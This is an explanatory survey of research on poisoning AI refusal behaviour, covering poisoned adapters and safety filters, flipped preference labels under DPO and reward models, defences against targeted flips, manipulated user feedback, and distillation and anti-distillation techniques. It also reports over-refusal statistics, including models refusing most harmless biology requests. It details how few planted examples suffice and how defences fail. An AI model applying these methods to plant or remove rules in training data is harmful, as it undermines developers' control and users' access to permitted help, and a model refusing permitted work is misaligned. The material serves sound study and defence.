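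An attacker could also target a competitor by name. One poisoned filter blocked 95% of harmless requests that mentioned ChatGPT, but under 12% of those that mentioned its rivals Claude or Gemini. Filters trained with other settings were less selective. In one case, a filter aimed at Gemini blocked 98% of requests that named it, but also 56% of those that named ChatGPT and 47% of those that named Claude. A language model wrote the test requests for these experiments, and it tends to write about all three products in the same way. Real requests are more varied, so the filter might wrongly block fewer requests that name a rival.

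Simpler versions of the attack had much less effect. At the same 1% poisoning rate, they made the filter block only 6% to 9.5% of requests that named the chosen product.

Teaching a filter to block harmless requests can indirectly make it block fewer harmful ones. A developer who finds that the filter blocks too many harmless requests may raise its threshold for blocking, which will let more jailbreaks through. Huang and colleagues found that this kind of poisoning can also directly cause a filter to miss harmful requests.

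The researchers tested two defences. In the first, a language model inspected every submitted jailbreak for signs of tampering before the update. It missed 10.3% of the poisoned submissions overall and 24% of those with one type of poisoning. It wrongly flagged 3.8% of the clean submissions. At the overall miss rate, about two of the attacker's 18 submissions would get through on average. The researchers did not report whether two would be enough for the attack to work, but an attacker could send more.

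The inspector was also supposed to remove the tampered part so that the developer could still use the rest. Of the submissions it correctly flagged, it deleted 35% entirely and left traces of the tampering in 56%. Discarding flagged submissions would be safer, but the developer would lose some genuine reports of new jailbreaks.

The second defence replaced the model that writes the variations with one trained to resist manipulation through its input. As a result, the share of professional law questions that were blocked fell from 98% to zero. But the researchers tested the defence only on that subject, with an attack written for the original model. They cite other work in which attackers overcame this model's protection by adapting their methods, and they expect the same to be possible here. They also doubt that a model built specially for the task would write variations as useful as a leading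 general-purpose model's.

Before publishing, the researchers told the developers they thought most likely to be affected, and received approval to release the work. They did not attack any company's real system, and such systems may have checks that their version lacked.

### What an attacker needs

The two studies involve very different kinds of access.

| | Poisoned chatbot | Poisoned safety filter |
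|---|---|---|
| What the attacker does | Trains an adapter that others install, or joins federated training as a client | Gets jailbreaks into the filter's next update |
| Planted examples for a narrow target | 20 of 10,000 | About 60 of 6,000 |
| Harmless requests affected | 73% on one party's health policy | 98% on professional law |
| Who is affected | Users of any product that includes the adapter or the shared model | Users of every chatbot behind the filter |
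| Size of the models tested | 7 to 13 billion parameters | 12 billion parameters |

In the main experiments by Al Mamun and colleagues, the attacker trains an adapter and puts it online for others to use, which is easy to do. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) reports that public sites such as Hugging Face host hundreds of thousands of community-made adapters, and that people often install them after only a quick check. The attacker still has to make the adapter attractive enough for someone to choose it.

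Someone who trains the whole adapter doesn't need to keep the poisoning rate low, because nobody else sees the training data. The results at 2% and 0.2% matter more for outsiders who contribute only some of the examples, such as a firm that writes refusals for a developer. Such a firm may supply most of the safety examples but a tiny share of the total. Twenty planted refusals are 0.2% of 10,000 examples, but they would be 6% of a set of 320 refusals. A developer who reads every refusal before training could plausibly find them, and Al Mamun and colleagues suggest this check for small collections. Contributors who judge answers instead of writing them can poison the training data through their preference comparisons.

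Attacking a safety filter takes less access than supplying a dataset or persuading someone to install a file, since anyone who can get jailbreaks into the filter's update process can try it. But the attacker has less control, because the developer decides which submissions to use and can change the process at any time. The next update might also undo the attack's effect if it contains enough harmless examples of the kind the filter wrongly learned to block.

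The evidence that narrow targets require fewer poisoned examples comes mainly from the chatbot experiments, where the attacker needed ten times fewer examples for one area of policy than for the broader targets. The filter experiments are harder to interpret. Huang and colleagues report that the filter blocked 39% to 50% of ordinary requests of all kinds at a 5% poisoning rate, which would mean that a broad target requires far more poisoning than professional law. But they also report rates of up to 88% at 1% poisoning. The amount of poisoning needed varied even among single subjects, since the same poisoning rate blocked twice as many questions about law as about high-school biology.

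### Why average scores hide the damage

Poisoning is also harder to notice when its target is narrow. Suppose one in every 1,000 requests to a chatbot concerns a certain party's health policy, and poisoning raises the refusal rate for those requests from 2% to 73%. The chatbot's overall refusal rate rises by only 0.07 percentage points. If the developer tests it on 250 randomly chosen harmless requests, there is a 78% chance that none concerns that policy.

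General tests of ability are no better at revealing the change. The poisoned Llama 2 models scored between 4.12 and 4.20 out of 5 for helpfulness, depending on the target, while refusing about 90% of the targeted requests. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) also altered the refusals in safety training, in this case to make models less likely to reject harmless requests. Adding, removing or rearranging parts of the refusals made almost no difference to the models' scores on six standard tests of ability, so a developer watching only those scores would not have known that the refusals had changed.

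Tests designed to measure over-refusal can also miss the problem. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, a 2026 paper, reports that recent models refused only 0.4% to 2.8% of the requests in XSTest, an older test, but 15% to 45% of those in FalseReject, a newer and harder one. A developer who used only XSTest could conclude that over-refusal had almost disappeared.

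Refusals can also be concentrated in one field without any sabotage. *RefusalBench* (2026) tested models on requests from biological research, 12 of which were harmless. Over five attempts at each harmless request, Claude Opus 4.7 refused 92% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused 42%. On the full set, which included riskier requests, Mistral Large 3 refused less than 1% and DeepSeek R1 refused none. Twelve requests are too few for a precise rate, and the high figures may reflect a deliberate policy of caution about biology. Still, the results show that a model can refuse most harmless requests in one specialist field without having been poisoned, so refusals caused by poisoning could be mistaken for ordinary caution.

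The way a request is presented also affects whether a model refuses it. Amazon's Nova Pro refused less than 1% of the same biology requests in their basic form and 87% when the researchers presented them differently. A tester could therefore check the right subject and still miss a planted refusal by asking in the wrong way. Testing refusals topic by topic is more promising than relying on averages, but the tester also has to cover different forms of each question.

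A developer who finds unusual refusals still has to work out which part of the system produced them. On OR-Bench-Hard, a set of harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, a separate filter blocked 17.4% of requests to Claude Opus 5, and the model itself declined a further 6.2%. The filter therefore caused about three quarters of the refusals that a user would attribute to the model. If an attacker had poisoned that filter, retraining the model would not remove the fault.

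## How few preference judgements does it take to change a rule?

A rater who compares two answers writes no text for a developer to inspect, and a dishonest choice can look like an honest difference of opinion. The model learns a prohibition from comparisons in which the rater preferred a refusal to an answer. An attacker can remove a real rule by reversing enough of these comparisons, or create a false one by making refusals win on a harmless subject.

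### From choices to a rule

To predict raters' choices, a reward model scores each answer and applies a formula called the Bradley-Terry model:

P(rater prefers the refusal) = 1 / (1 + e^−(refusal's score − answer's score))

Two answers with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being chosen, and a lead of 2.2 gives the higher-scoring answer a 90% chance. Developers look for the scores that make the recorded choices most probable, as *Policy Teaching via Data Poisoning in Learning from Human Preferences* (Nika, Nöther and colleagues, 2025) describes. They then train the language model to produce high-scoring answers without moving too far from the version they started with. A setting called β controls how strongly training keeps the model close to that version. In the ideal case, the finished model's odds of refusing are its original odds multiplied by e^(refusal's score lead / β).

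Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the language model directly on the raters' choices, without a reward model. It uses the same relation in reverse to calculate each answer's score from how much more likely the model has become to give that answer, and adjusts the model until these implied scores fit the choices.

### Outvoting the honest raters

Suppose a developer has 100,000 comparisons. In 50 of them, raters chose between answering and refusing a question about which cleaning products are dangerous to mix. They preferred the answer 45 times and the refusal 5 times. If the model learns about this subject only from these 50 comparisons, the best-fitting score lead for answering over refusing is the natural logarithm of 45/5, or about 2.2.

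An attacker who flips 21 of the 45 comparisons that favoured answering, about 0.02% of the data, makes refusal the preferred response by 26 to 24. If the attacker can only add comparisons, 41 new ones, about 0.04% of the data, are enough for refusal to win by 46 to 45. Deleting 41 of the comparisons that favoured answering would also work, since it leaves 4 for answering and 5 for refusing.

A narrow majority in the data does not guarantee that the finished model will usually refuse. After 21 flips, refusal leads by only 0.08. With β at 0.1, a model that started with even odds of refusing would refuse 69% of the time, but one that originally refused 1% of these requests would refuse only about 2%. To make the second model refuse more than half the time, the attacker would have to flip 26 comparisons, or all 45 if β were 1. These figures assume that training continues until the fit is exact,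 which seldom happens in practice.

The number of flips needed to change a rule depends on how many honest comparisons concern its subject. The table keeps the total at 100,000 and the honest split at nine to one.

| Comparisons on the subject | Flips that make refusal preferred | Additions that make refusal preferred | Flips as a share of all data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 21 | 41 | 0.02% |
| 500 | 201 | 401 | 0.2% |
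| 5,000 | 2,001 | 4,001 | 2% |

If the developer collected another 900,000 comparisons on other subjects, the first attack would still take 21 flips, but its poisoning rate would fall to 0.002%. A low overall poisoning rate is therefore little evidence that a particular rule is safe. Rules are even easier to change on subjects that divide honest raters. If raters favour answering by 26 to 24, two flips reverse the result.

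Real models also learn about a subject from related ones. Suppose a model learns from 500 comparisons about household chemistry, and each influences it a tenth as much as a comparison about cleaning products. If 450 of them favour answering, the combined weight is 90 to 10 in favour of answering, and the attacker needs 41 flips instead of 21. But if the related comparisons are about making poisons and 450 favour refusal, the combined weight is 50 to 50, and one flip is enough. The figure of a tenth is invented, and a developer would struggle to measure the real one. Harmless subjects that closely resemble dangerous ones are still probably the easiest to make a model refuse.

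### The first experiments

In 2023, Rando and Tramèr poisoned comparisons to plant a trigger word that made a model give harmful answers. Two other early experiments showed that a modest share of the data could change a chatbot's behaviour, though neither targeted prohibitions. In one of them, *RLHFPoison*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2023) tried to make a model give longer answers, which would cost customers more because AI companies often charge by length. RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback, the method that uses a reward model.

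The researchers flipped 5% of the labels in a public collection of safety comparisons. They started with pairs in which the rater had preferred the shorter answer, removed those whose reversal would most disturb the reward model's judgement of safety, and flipped the ones with the greatest difference in length. The poisoned chatbot gave a longer answer than the clean one on 73% of test requests, and its answers averaged 86 tokens (the word fragments that models process), up from 63. When the researchers instead flipped the same number of suitable pairs chosen at random, the chatbot gave longer answers on 57% of requests.

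Careful selection also made the attack harder to notice, because the share of harmful answers rose from 7.4% to 9.9%, compared with 13.7% after the random flips. As a defence, the researchers discarded the 5% of comparisons that the reward model fit worst. The poisoned chatbot still gave longer answers on 65% of requests, and its share of harmful answers rose to 12%. The filter probably removed some honest comparisons that taught safety.

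In *Best-of-Venom*, Baumgärtner, Gao and colleagues (2024) added new comparisons instead of flipping old ones. They wanted a model to mention a particular company, group or organisation favourably or unfavourably, whatever the user had asked. They tested 24 attacks, combining six names, two attitudes and two datasets. They added 3,500 comparisons to one dataset of 349,000 (1%) and 2,000 to the other, which had about 44,000 (nearly 5%).

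In 80% to 95% of cases, averaged over the six names, the poisoned reward models scored the answers the attacker wanted higher than the ones honest raters had chosen. The researchers then had the language model write 32 answers to each request, picked the one with the highest score and trained the model on it. After three rounds, 18 of the 24 attacks had succeeded. An attack counted as successful if at least 10% of the top-scoring answers contained the wanted mention and the share was rising. In ten of the twelve attacks that aimed for favourable mentions, the share was at least 95%.

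The reward models still predicted about 72% of ordinary choices after the poisoning, so a developer who checked their accuracy would have found nothing wrong. But the attackers had also added their answers to the examples that the language model learned to imitate. The results therefore don't show what poisoned comparisons can do alone. When the researchers used a clean reward model to pick among the poisoned model's answers, it rarely chose one with a planted mention until most of the answers contained one. The researchers suggest that developers take the comparisons and the example answers from separate sources.

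### Removing a real rule

In *SAFER*, Shi, Xie and colleagues (2026) later tried to weaken prohibitions without a trigger. They trained reward models on about 102,000 safety comparisons. They used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a model's internal activity into features that people can try to interpret, to help find 32 features related to safety, such as one that responded to harmful or discriminatory content. They then reversed the preference in the comparisons where these features most strongly separated the preferred answer from the rejected one.

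| Labels flipped, smaller of two models | Safety score | General chat score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 92.3 | 89.4 |
| 0.5%, chosen with the safety features | 83.1 | 89.1 |
| 0.5%, random | 93.2 | 91.9 |
| 5%, chosen with the safety features | 71.8 | 91.3 |
| 5%, random | 92.8 | 84.1 |

Flipping about 510 well-chosen preference judgements lowered the safety score by nine points and left the chat score almost unchanged. Even ten times as many random flips had no clear effect on safety. Results were similar for the larger model, whose safety score fell from 94.9 to 86.9 after 0.5% of the judgements were selected and flipped. A developer who uses the effect of ordinary labelling errors to estimate the danger would therefore badly underestimate what an attacker can do.

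Shi and colleagues tested the reward models but did not train a chatbot with them, so the effect on refusals is unknown. Their attacker could study the whole dataset and a reward model trained on it. An outside rater who sees a few hundred comparisons would not have the information to rank them the same way. For a narrow subject, though, the rater may not need to rank them, because almost any comparison on that subject will help.

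### How many judgements theory requires

Nika and colleagues analysed an attacker who adds comparisons to an honest dataset to give the model a chosen policy. The attacker knows how training works and can write pairs of answers that differ in any desired way. The researchers proved that the number of added comparisons sufficient for the attack grows in proportion to the size of the honest dataset, both for DPO and for training with a reward model.

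*Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (Yang, Xu and Lai, 2026) describes this as the number an attacker needs, but the theorem does not rule out an attack that needs fewer. Nika and colleagues give a separate lower bound for DPO, equal to a term that grows with the distance between the starting model and the attacker's target, minus the number of honest comparisons. With a large dataset, this bound can fall below zero, and then it does not rule out any attack.

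The poisoning rate can also be tiny when the number of judgements an attacker must add grows in proportion to the dataset. If the developer in the cleaning example doubled the whole dataset, the subject would have 90 choices for answering and 10 for refusing. The attacker would need 81 additions instead of 41, still about 0.04% of the data.

Yang and colleagues studied flipped labels, assuming a log-linear policy, which describes each answer by a fixed list of numbers called features, such as its length or whether it is a refusal. The model multiplies each feature by a weight, adds up the results, and chooses each answer with probability proportional to e raised to its total, just as Scobee and Sastry's drivers choose a route. Training changes only the weights.

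Each comparison pushes the weights towards the answer the rater preferred. The gradient is the sum of these pushes, and training settles where they cancel out. If the model gives the rater's choice an 80% chance, the comparison pushes towards that choice with a strength of 0.2. If an attacker flips the label, the comparison pushes the other way with a strength of 0.8, a total change of 1. The change is also 1 if the model gives the choice a 60% chance, because the strengths are then 0.4 and 0.6.

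One flip therefore shifts the gradient by a fixed amount, which is β times the difference between the two answers' features. An attacker can calculate the effect of every possible flip before training begins. This leads to a minimum for the number of flips:

number of flips ≥ ‖g‖ / (2β)

Here g is the combined push of the honest data at the attacker's target weights, and ‖g‖ is its strength. The flips have to cancel this push, or training will move the model away from those weights. The 2 appears because the theory limits the length of each answer's feature vector to 1, so two answers can differ by at most 2 and one flip can change the push by at most 2β.

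We can check this against the 50 comparisons about cleaning products. Suppose the model starts with even odds of answering and refusing, the attacker wants to keep it there, and an answer and a refusal differ by the maximum of 2. At even odds, each comparison pushes with strength β. With 45 pushing towards answering and 5 towards refusing, ‖g‖ is 40β, and the formula gives a minimum of 20 flips. That produces a tie of 25 to 25, and a 21st flip makes refusal preferred. The other 99,950 comparisons don't affect the result if they concern unrelated features. A smaller β doesn't raise the minimum in this example, because it shrinks ‖g‖ by the same factor.

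The same paper provides certificates, which are conditions under which no attack with K flips can reach the target exactly. One of them is

‖g‖² > B² × (K + μK(K − 1))

B is the largest change any single flip can make. The number μ, between 0 and 1, measures how closely the changes from the two most similar flips lie along the same line. Suppose ‖g‖ is ten times B. The certificate then rules out every attack with up to 99 flips if μ is 0, but only those with up to 9 if μ is 1, because changes in the same direction add up faster.

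Certificates of this kind would be hard to use on real data, where two nearly identical comparisons are enough to bring μ close to 1. A developer also needs honest data to calculate g. Each certificate covers only one target, but a saboteur who wants refusals on a subject would accept many slightly different models. The certificates are also restricted to log-linear policies, whereas training a large language model normally changes its features as well as its weights. Yang and colleagues show that a flip then shifts the gradient by an amount that depends on the model's current state, so an attacker cannot calculate a fixed effect in advance and the simple minimum no longer applies.

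### Why some attacks need so little

Pathmanathan, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) found in *Is Poisoning a Real Threat to LLM Alignment?* that the amount of poisoning needed can differ greatly within a single dataset. They trained models with DPO on 42,537 comparisons about harmless behaviour. In some attacks they only flipped labels. In others they also added a trigger to the end of the poisoned requests, so that the model would learn to give harmful answers whenever the trigger appeared.

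With the trigger, flipping about 212 comparisons, or 0.5% of the data, had a strong effect. The researchers chose the comparisons on which a clean model had most confidently learned the rater's preference. After five passes through the data, the poisoned model's answers averaged 3.4 for harmfulness on a scale from 1 to 5. Random flips had to cover 4% of the data to reach the same level. Without the trigger, flipping a chosen 25% of the data, more than 10,000 comparisons, had about the same effect as flipping a random 50%.

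Local scarcity can explain most of this gap. No honest comparison contains the trigger, so the attacker supplies all the direct evidence about how the model should behave when the trigger appears. To make a model harmful without a trigger, the attacker has to outweigh thousands of honest comparisons about harmful requests. In the theory, ‖g‖ is usually much smaller for a target that differs from the honest model only in rare situations than for one that differs everywhere.

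The bounds also apply to an attacker who wants to reach a particular policy, while many experiments count partial damage as success. After the 0.5% attack by Shi and colleagues, the reward model still had a safety score of 83.1. In practice, a rule can become unreliable long before an attacker fully reverses it.

Pathmanathan and colleagues also found that a lower β made poisoning more effective, as the cleaning example suggests. A developer could raise β, but the model would also learn less from honest raters. The best comparisons to flip differed between models. Llama 2's barely overlapped with the other two models', and Mistral and Gemma had only 22% of their top 0.5% in common. An attacker who chose comparisons using a different model from the one being trained would lose much of the benefit of choosing carefully.

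### Defences built for random errors

Raters make mistakes, and several versions of DPO are designed to correct for them. One version assumes that every label has the same chance of being wrong. Suppose random errors reverse 30% of labels. The original split of 45 to 5 in favour of answering becomes, on average, 33 to 17. Given the error rate, the method can work backwards to recover 45 to 5.

A deliberate attack violates this correction's assumption that errors are random. After the 21 chosen flips, the developer sees 26 choices for refusing and 24 for answering. If the method still assumes 30% random errors, it estimates an honest count of 27.5 to 22.5, which widens the attacker's false majority from 2 choices to 5.

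In *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (October 2026), Yang, Xu and Lai used three methods to flip 30% of the labels in a set of 160,000 comparisons from Reddit. They intended this as a severe test, not an estimate of how common attacks are. They then measured how far each trained model's choices differed from those of a model trained on the honest labels, with 0 meaning no difference.

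| Training method | Random flips | Flips with the largest possible effects | Flips chosen to reach a target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DPO | 0.041 | 0.155 | 0.289 |
| Correction for random errors | 0.010 | 0.304 | 1.079 |
| Trimming | 0.039 | 0.018 | 0.335 |
| Trimming plus a penalty | 0.092 | 0.080 | 0.118 |
| Method for shifts in who the raters are | 0.098 | 0.101 | 0.103 |

The correction reduced the damage from random flips by three quarters, but made the damage from targeted flips almost four times as large. A developer who tested it only on random errors would choose the method in the table that performs worst against a targeted attack.

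The researchers devised trimming, which removes the comparisons where a flip could have the largest effect, up to the number that an attacker might have flipped. A developer can calculate this effect without knowing whether anyone has changed the label, because it depends only on β and the two answers' features. Trimming worked very well when the attacker had flipped exactly the comparisons it removes. Against targeted flips, it removed only 42% of the flipped comparisons, along with many honest ones, and did worse than ordinary DPO.

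The researchers improved it by adding a penalty for moving away from the starting model. The penalty accounted for most of the improvement, since it reduced the difference to 0.130 without trimming. It also does some harm when nobody is attacking, leaving a difference of 0.069 on clean data. The method in the last row, which others had designed to handle changes in who the raters are, did best against the targeted attack but left a difference of 0.096 on clean data.

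These results don't show that the methods would protect a narrow rule. The tests averaged the differences over 5,000 requests, and a subject as rare as the cleaning example would account for only two or three of them. Trimming might even weaken prohibitions. A refusal usually differs more from an answer than two answers differ from each other, so trimming could remove many of the comparisons that teach a model what to refuse. Yang and colleagues did not test this, and most of their experiments used log-linear models.

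### Ratings from ordinary users

Paid raters may have reasons to misreport their preferences, but the developer knows whom it has hired. Many chatbots also let ordinary users rate an answer with a thumbs up or down. A developer can pair a liked and a disliked answer to the same request to form a comparison, or train the model directly towards liked answers and away from disliked ones.

Users choose what to ask, unlike paid raters, who usually judge what a developer sends them. A saboteur who uses the chatbot can therefore ask repeatedly about a subject that few others raise and supply most of the ratings on it. But users can't write the chatbot's answers. If the chatbot refuses 2% of requests about cleaning products, a saboteur would have to make about 2,050 requests to find 41 refusals to praise. Giving ordinary answers low ratings would be quicker, because the other 98% of requests produce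 them. A saboteur who wants to remove a prohibition would struggle to find forbidden answers to praise, since a well-trained model seldom gives them.

Baumgärtner and colleagues found a similar limit in their attacks. They concluded that attackers who could poison only the reward model would probably succeed only if the language model already produced the content they wanted in more than about 5% of its answers. That figure may not apply to refusals, but there too, this kind of training can only reinforce answers that the model sometimes gives.

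Some preference data already comes from public votes. Stanford Human Preferences, the larger dataset that Baumgärtner and colleagues poisoned, derives its comparisons from votes on Reddit. Manipulating such a comparison is harder if many people have voted. A saboteur needs 101 extra votes to reverse the order of two replies with 400 and 300 votes, but only two if the replies have four and three. Rare subjects are likely to have both few comparisons and few votes behind each one.

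Honest users can also weaken a real prohibition. In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) studied users' written replies to chatbot answers, not thumbs ratings, in two large public collections of conversations. Users tended to praise a model when it didn't refuse an improper request, and requests that drew praise were slightly more toxic than a random selection. In one collection, many of the praised answers came from jailbreak attempts in which users praised the model to encourage it. Refusals made up less than 3% of the answers and were about as common before praise as before complaints.

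Liu and colleagues warn that simply promoting praised answers and suppressing criticised ones can make a model worse. GPT-4o-mini, which they used to label feedback as positive, negative or absent, was right only 55% of the time on complete conversations. They did not test a deliberate attack, so their results show how noisy user feedback is, but not how many false ratings would change a rule. Still, a saboteur who praised a chatbot for breaking a rule would be hard to tell apart from the ordinary users who already do so.

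## Who gains from misleading a learner, and can the gain be removed?

Someone who praises a chatbot for breaking a rule usually wants the forbidden answer. Other people can gain from a learner's mistakes without using the learner. If self-driving cars all treated a certain bridge as closed, a haulage company whose lorries cross it every day would face less traffic. Whether the company would try to cause this depends on the cost and on whether it can get examples into the training data.

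### What it costs to mislead

Suppose the haulage company also sells driving data. If nobody else supplies drives near the bridge, fifty minutes of detours are enough to make a learner infer that the bridge is closed. If the data also includes 100 honest drives, 67 of which cross the bridge, a learner that allows no exceptions to a rule will never infer a closure. The more forgiving learner, which allows for 5% of drivers ignoring a closure, would need 138 detours. That is 23 hours of driving for a benefit that might last for years, and the company can keep using the bridge whenever it isn't recording. If it also controls everyone else's recordings, it can delete the crossings and skip the detours.

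A rater with a stake in the outcome needs even less effort to mislead the learner, because a dishonest choice takes no longer than an honest one. A party member who wants a chatbot to avoid questions about a scandal might need only 21 dishonest choices if the developer has 50 comparisons on the subject. But the rater has to receive those comparisons, and could lose the job if colleagues judge the same answers differently.

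A firm that wants a chatbot to avoid a competitor's name first needs a way to influence the chatbot's training. *Enhancing Prompt Injection Attacks to LLMs via Poisoning Alignment* (2024) lists three: publishing a dataset that developers might use, doing paid rating work, and giving feedback as an ordinary user. The attack can take little effort, since 18 submissions were enough to poison the experimental safety filter that blocked requests naming ChatGPT. The risk of getting caught is probably a bigger deterrent, because blocking one company's name makes that company's competitors obvious suspects.

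Publishers and other owners of text may not want AI companies to use it. They can easily get altered text to the companies, because the companies collect it themselves. But paying readers also have to put up with any changes an owner makes.

A rival developer would gain the most from making a competitor's model useless, but it normally has no influence over that model's training. It does if the competitor trains on answers from the rival's own model. The rival is then a demonstrator, and could teach the competitor's model that an allowed subject is forbidden by having its own model refuse to discuss it. But its customers would get the same refusals, unless it could tell their requests from the competitor's. The haulage company has a lighter burden, because it has to take a detour only on the drives it records.

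### Copying on a large scale

Training one AI model on another's answers is called distillation. Developers routinely distil their own models into smaller, cheaper ones, but they object when competitors do it. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses three Chinese companies of copying from its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic counted more than 13 million exchanges by MiniMax, 3.4 million by Moonshot AI and 150,000 by DeepSeek. MiniMax's campaign was still running when Anthropic released a new model, and within 24 hours MiniMax had moved nearly half its traffic to that model.

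DeepSeek allegedly used Claude in two ways that bear on prohibitions. Its accounts had Claude grade answers against set criteria, as a rater would, and write censorship-safe alternatives to politically sensitive questions. Anthropic thinks DeepSeek probably wanted these alternatives to train its own models to steer conversations away from censored topics. If so, DeepSeek was relying on a competitor's model for examples to teach its own prohibitions, and the competitor could have supplied misleading ones.

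OpenAI and Google also reported being copied that February, and Google cited an attack of 100,000 queries, according to Lawfare, a publication on law and national security. In an April memo, the White House accused mostly China-based actors of "industrial-scale campaigns", according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). The National Security Agency (NSA), the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency CISA issued a joint advisory in September. They named six companies that they said had extracted billions of tokens since 2024, according to Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026).

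These accounts all come from the companies that say they were copied and from their government. Anthropic bases its accusations on network addresses, account data and reports from other companies, but outsiders can't check most of this evidence. The trade publication TechInformed reported that none of the three companies Anthropic accused had responded publicly by the time of publication.

A copied model can also lack prohibitions without anyone intending it. Anthropic warns that illicit copies are unlikely to keep the original's safeguards. One likely reason is that an imitator who asks for code and reasoning collects very few refusals. The copy then resembles the models that Al Mamun and colleagues trained without safety examples.

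### Spoiling the copies

Imitators especially want reasoning traces, the text a model writes while working through a problem. *Antidistillation Sampling* (Savani, Trockman and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to make these traces bad training material. A language model writes by repeatedly choosing the next token according to a set of probabilities, and the method shifts those probabilities towards tokens that would make a model trained on them perform worse.

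The developer doesn't know what model the imitator will train, so it uses a stand-in. It first works out which small change to the stand-in's parameters would make it worse at a task such as mathematics, and makes a spoiled copy with that change. Training on a token makes that token more probable. If the spoiled copy already favours a token more than the stand-in does, training on it therefore tends to push a model in the same harmful direction. This gives each possible token a harm score:

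harm = (ln of its probability in the spoiled copy − ln of its probability in the stand-in) / size of the change

Leaving aside the usual setting for randomness, the protected model then chooses each token with a probability proportional to

p × e^(λ × harm)

where p is the token's ordinary probability and λ sets the strength of the poisoning. Suppose two tokens normally have probabilities of 60% and 40%, and λ × harm is 0 for the first and 1 for the second. The second token's probability rises to 64%. One such choice changes little, but a long trace contains thousands.

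Savani and colleagues protected a model with 7 billion parameters and trained an imitator, a 3-billion-parameter model from another family, on its traces. The protected model still solved 70% of a set of mathematics problems, while the imitator did worse than before training. Making the traces more random could harm the imitator as much, but only if the protected model's own accuracy fell to 20%.

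*Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting* (Ma, Yeoh and colleagues, 2026) describes a method in which a second model rewrites the protected model's reasoning after it finishes, while keeping the answer correct. To find good instructions for the second model, the researchers had another model propose candidates, trained trial imitators on the rewritten traces, and recorded which instructions harmed the imitators most. The best rewriting cut imitators' accuracy by up to 61.3%, while the protected model's accuracy held steady or improved. Stronger imitators lost more accuracy, perhaps because they are better at learning the corrupted reasoning.

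The same team used rewriting to plant a watermark, a link between a trigger and a particular response that the developer can later test for in a suspected copy. A few queries were enough to find it, with almost no false alarms. With the watermark, a developer put a specific behaviour into someone else's model through its own model's answers. A developer might be able to plant a refusal in the same way, though Ma and colleagues did not try it.

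An imitator who can recognise spoiled traces can discard them or ask again. Hartman, Choraria and colleagues (2026) point out in *Hiding in Plain Sight* that the 2025 method often produces broken grammar, nonsense tokens and repeated words. Their alternative, TARS, deletes sentences instead of altering them. It looks for sentences that the model's attention keeps returning to later in the trace, and removes plans, expressions of doubt and self-checks first. The final answer stays the same because the model has already produced it.

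TARS is an omission attack by a demonstrator on its own demonstrations. Imitators learned less from the shortened traces across two protected models, four small imitators and three sets of problems. Hartman and colleagues checked whether imitators pick up the original model's reliance on these sentences. On mathematics problems, the correlation between the two models' rankings of the sentences rose from 0.70 before distillation to 0.78 after. Most of the agreement existed before distillation, so this is fairly weak evidence for their explanation of why TARS works.

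All three methods change what honest customers read. *Lossless Anti-Distillation Sampling* (Diao, Gai and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that avoids this and is aimed at imitators who spread their requests over many accounts. A model's answer depends partly on random numbers. The method gives the same random numbers to, say, the third request of a certain kind from every account. A customer with one account sees answers as varied as before, but an imitator with 100 accounts keeps collecting near-duplicates.

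In the simplest version of the theory, the upper limit on an imitator's error normally shrinks with the square root of the total number of requests. Under the method, it shrinks only with the square root of the number of requests per account. With 100 accounts, the limit is therefore ten times higher, and the imitator learns nothing from the extra 99. In practice, the effect depends on how many different kinds of request the task involves. Imitators did worse in tests on images, mathematics and code, even though every answer they had collected was genuine.

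### What further training repairs

Hartman and colleagues describe the contest as a game in which the developer looks for the alterations that would leave the imitator with the largest error, even if the imitator then chose the best training method available. Most tests of these defences let the imitator train only once, on the copied traces. In *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning*, Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues (2026) added a second stage, in which the imitator tries each problem many times and training reinforces the attempts that reach the right answer.

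The researchers applied the 2025 method at three strengths, which cut the protected model's own accuracy by 10%, 30% and 86%. Straight after distillation, imitators trained on the spoiled traces were clearly worse than one trained on unspoiled traces. After reinforcement learning, the imitators from the two weaker settings had almost caught up. They also did better than a model that had reinforcement learning alone, so copying the spoiled traces still helped them. Damage from the strongest setting lasted, but that setting made the protected model so poor that it had little left to copy. The researchers doubt that a company would accept even the 10% loss.

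They also tested the defence that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google actually use, which is to show customers a summary of the reasoning instead of the full trace. A weak model expanded the summaries into approximate traces. After reinforcement learning, an imitator trained on these did about as well as one trained on the full traces from Claude Sonnet 4.6 or GPT-5 mini. The team had no full Gemini traces for comparison.

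The imitators that went through both stages had at most 3 billion parameters, and all the problems were mathematical. The experiments don't show whether trace rewriting, TARS or Diao and colleagues' method would hold up better. Still, a defence that worked only against imitators that stop after the first stage would be of little use, because many developers already use both stages.

A planted refusal might survive reinforcement learning better than bad reasoning does. If the imitator refuses a kind of question 99% of the time, sixteen attempts will produce at least one answer only 15% of the time, so there will seldom be an answer to strengthen. Many questions about politics or law also have no answer that a program can check, so this sort of training would probably leave them out. This is a conjecture, but a fairly cheap experiment could settle it.

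### Text that works against its reader

Owners of text have begun to get their own tools. *TextCloak* (2026) describes a language model that rewrites text so that it still reads naturally but harms models fine-tuned on it. The rewriting model learns by trial and error, earning more reward the worse a simulated imitator performs. It impaired fine-tuning in tests with six datasets and nine language models.

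An owner could try to make a model refuse requests instead of damaging it generally. Safety-trained models already associate certain warnings and disclaimers with declining to help. If an owner added such language to harmless text, a model fine-tuned on it might learn to treat the subject as forbidden, or become more cautious about other subjects too. The experiments with planted refusals make this plausible. But the owner's readers would also see the disclaimers, and an AI company could remove a standard phrase once it noticed it. The method would be most promising against someone who fine-tunes on little besides the owner's text. One owner's pages are a tiny share of a web-scale collection, but they may make up most of the text about that owner.

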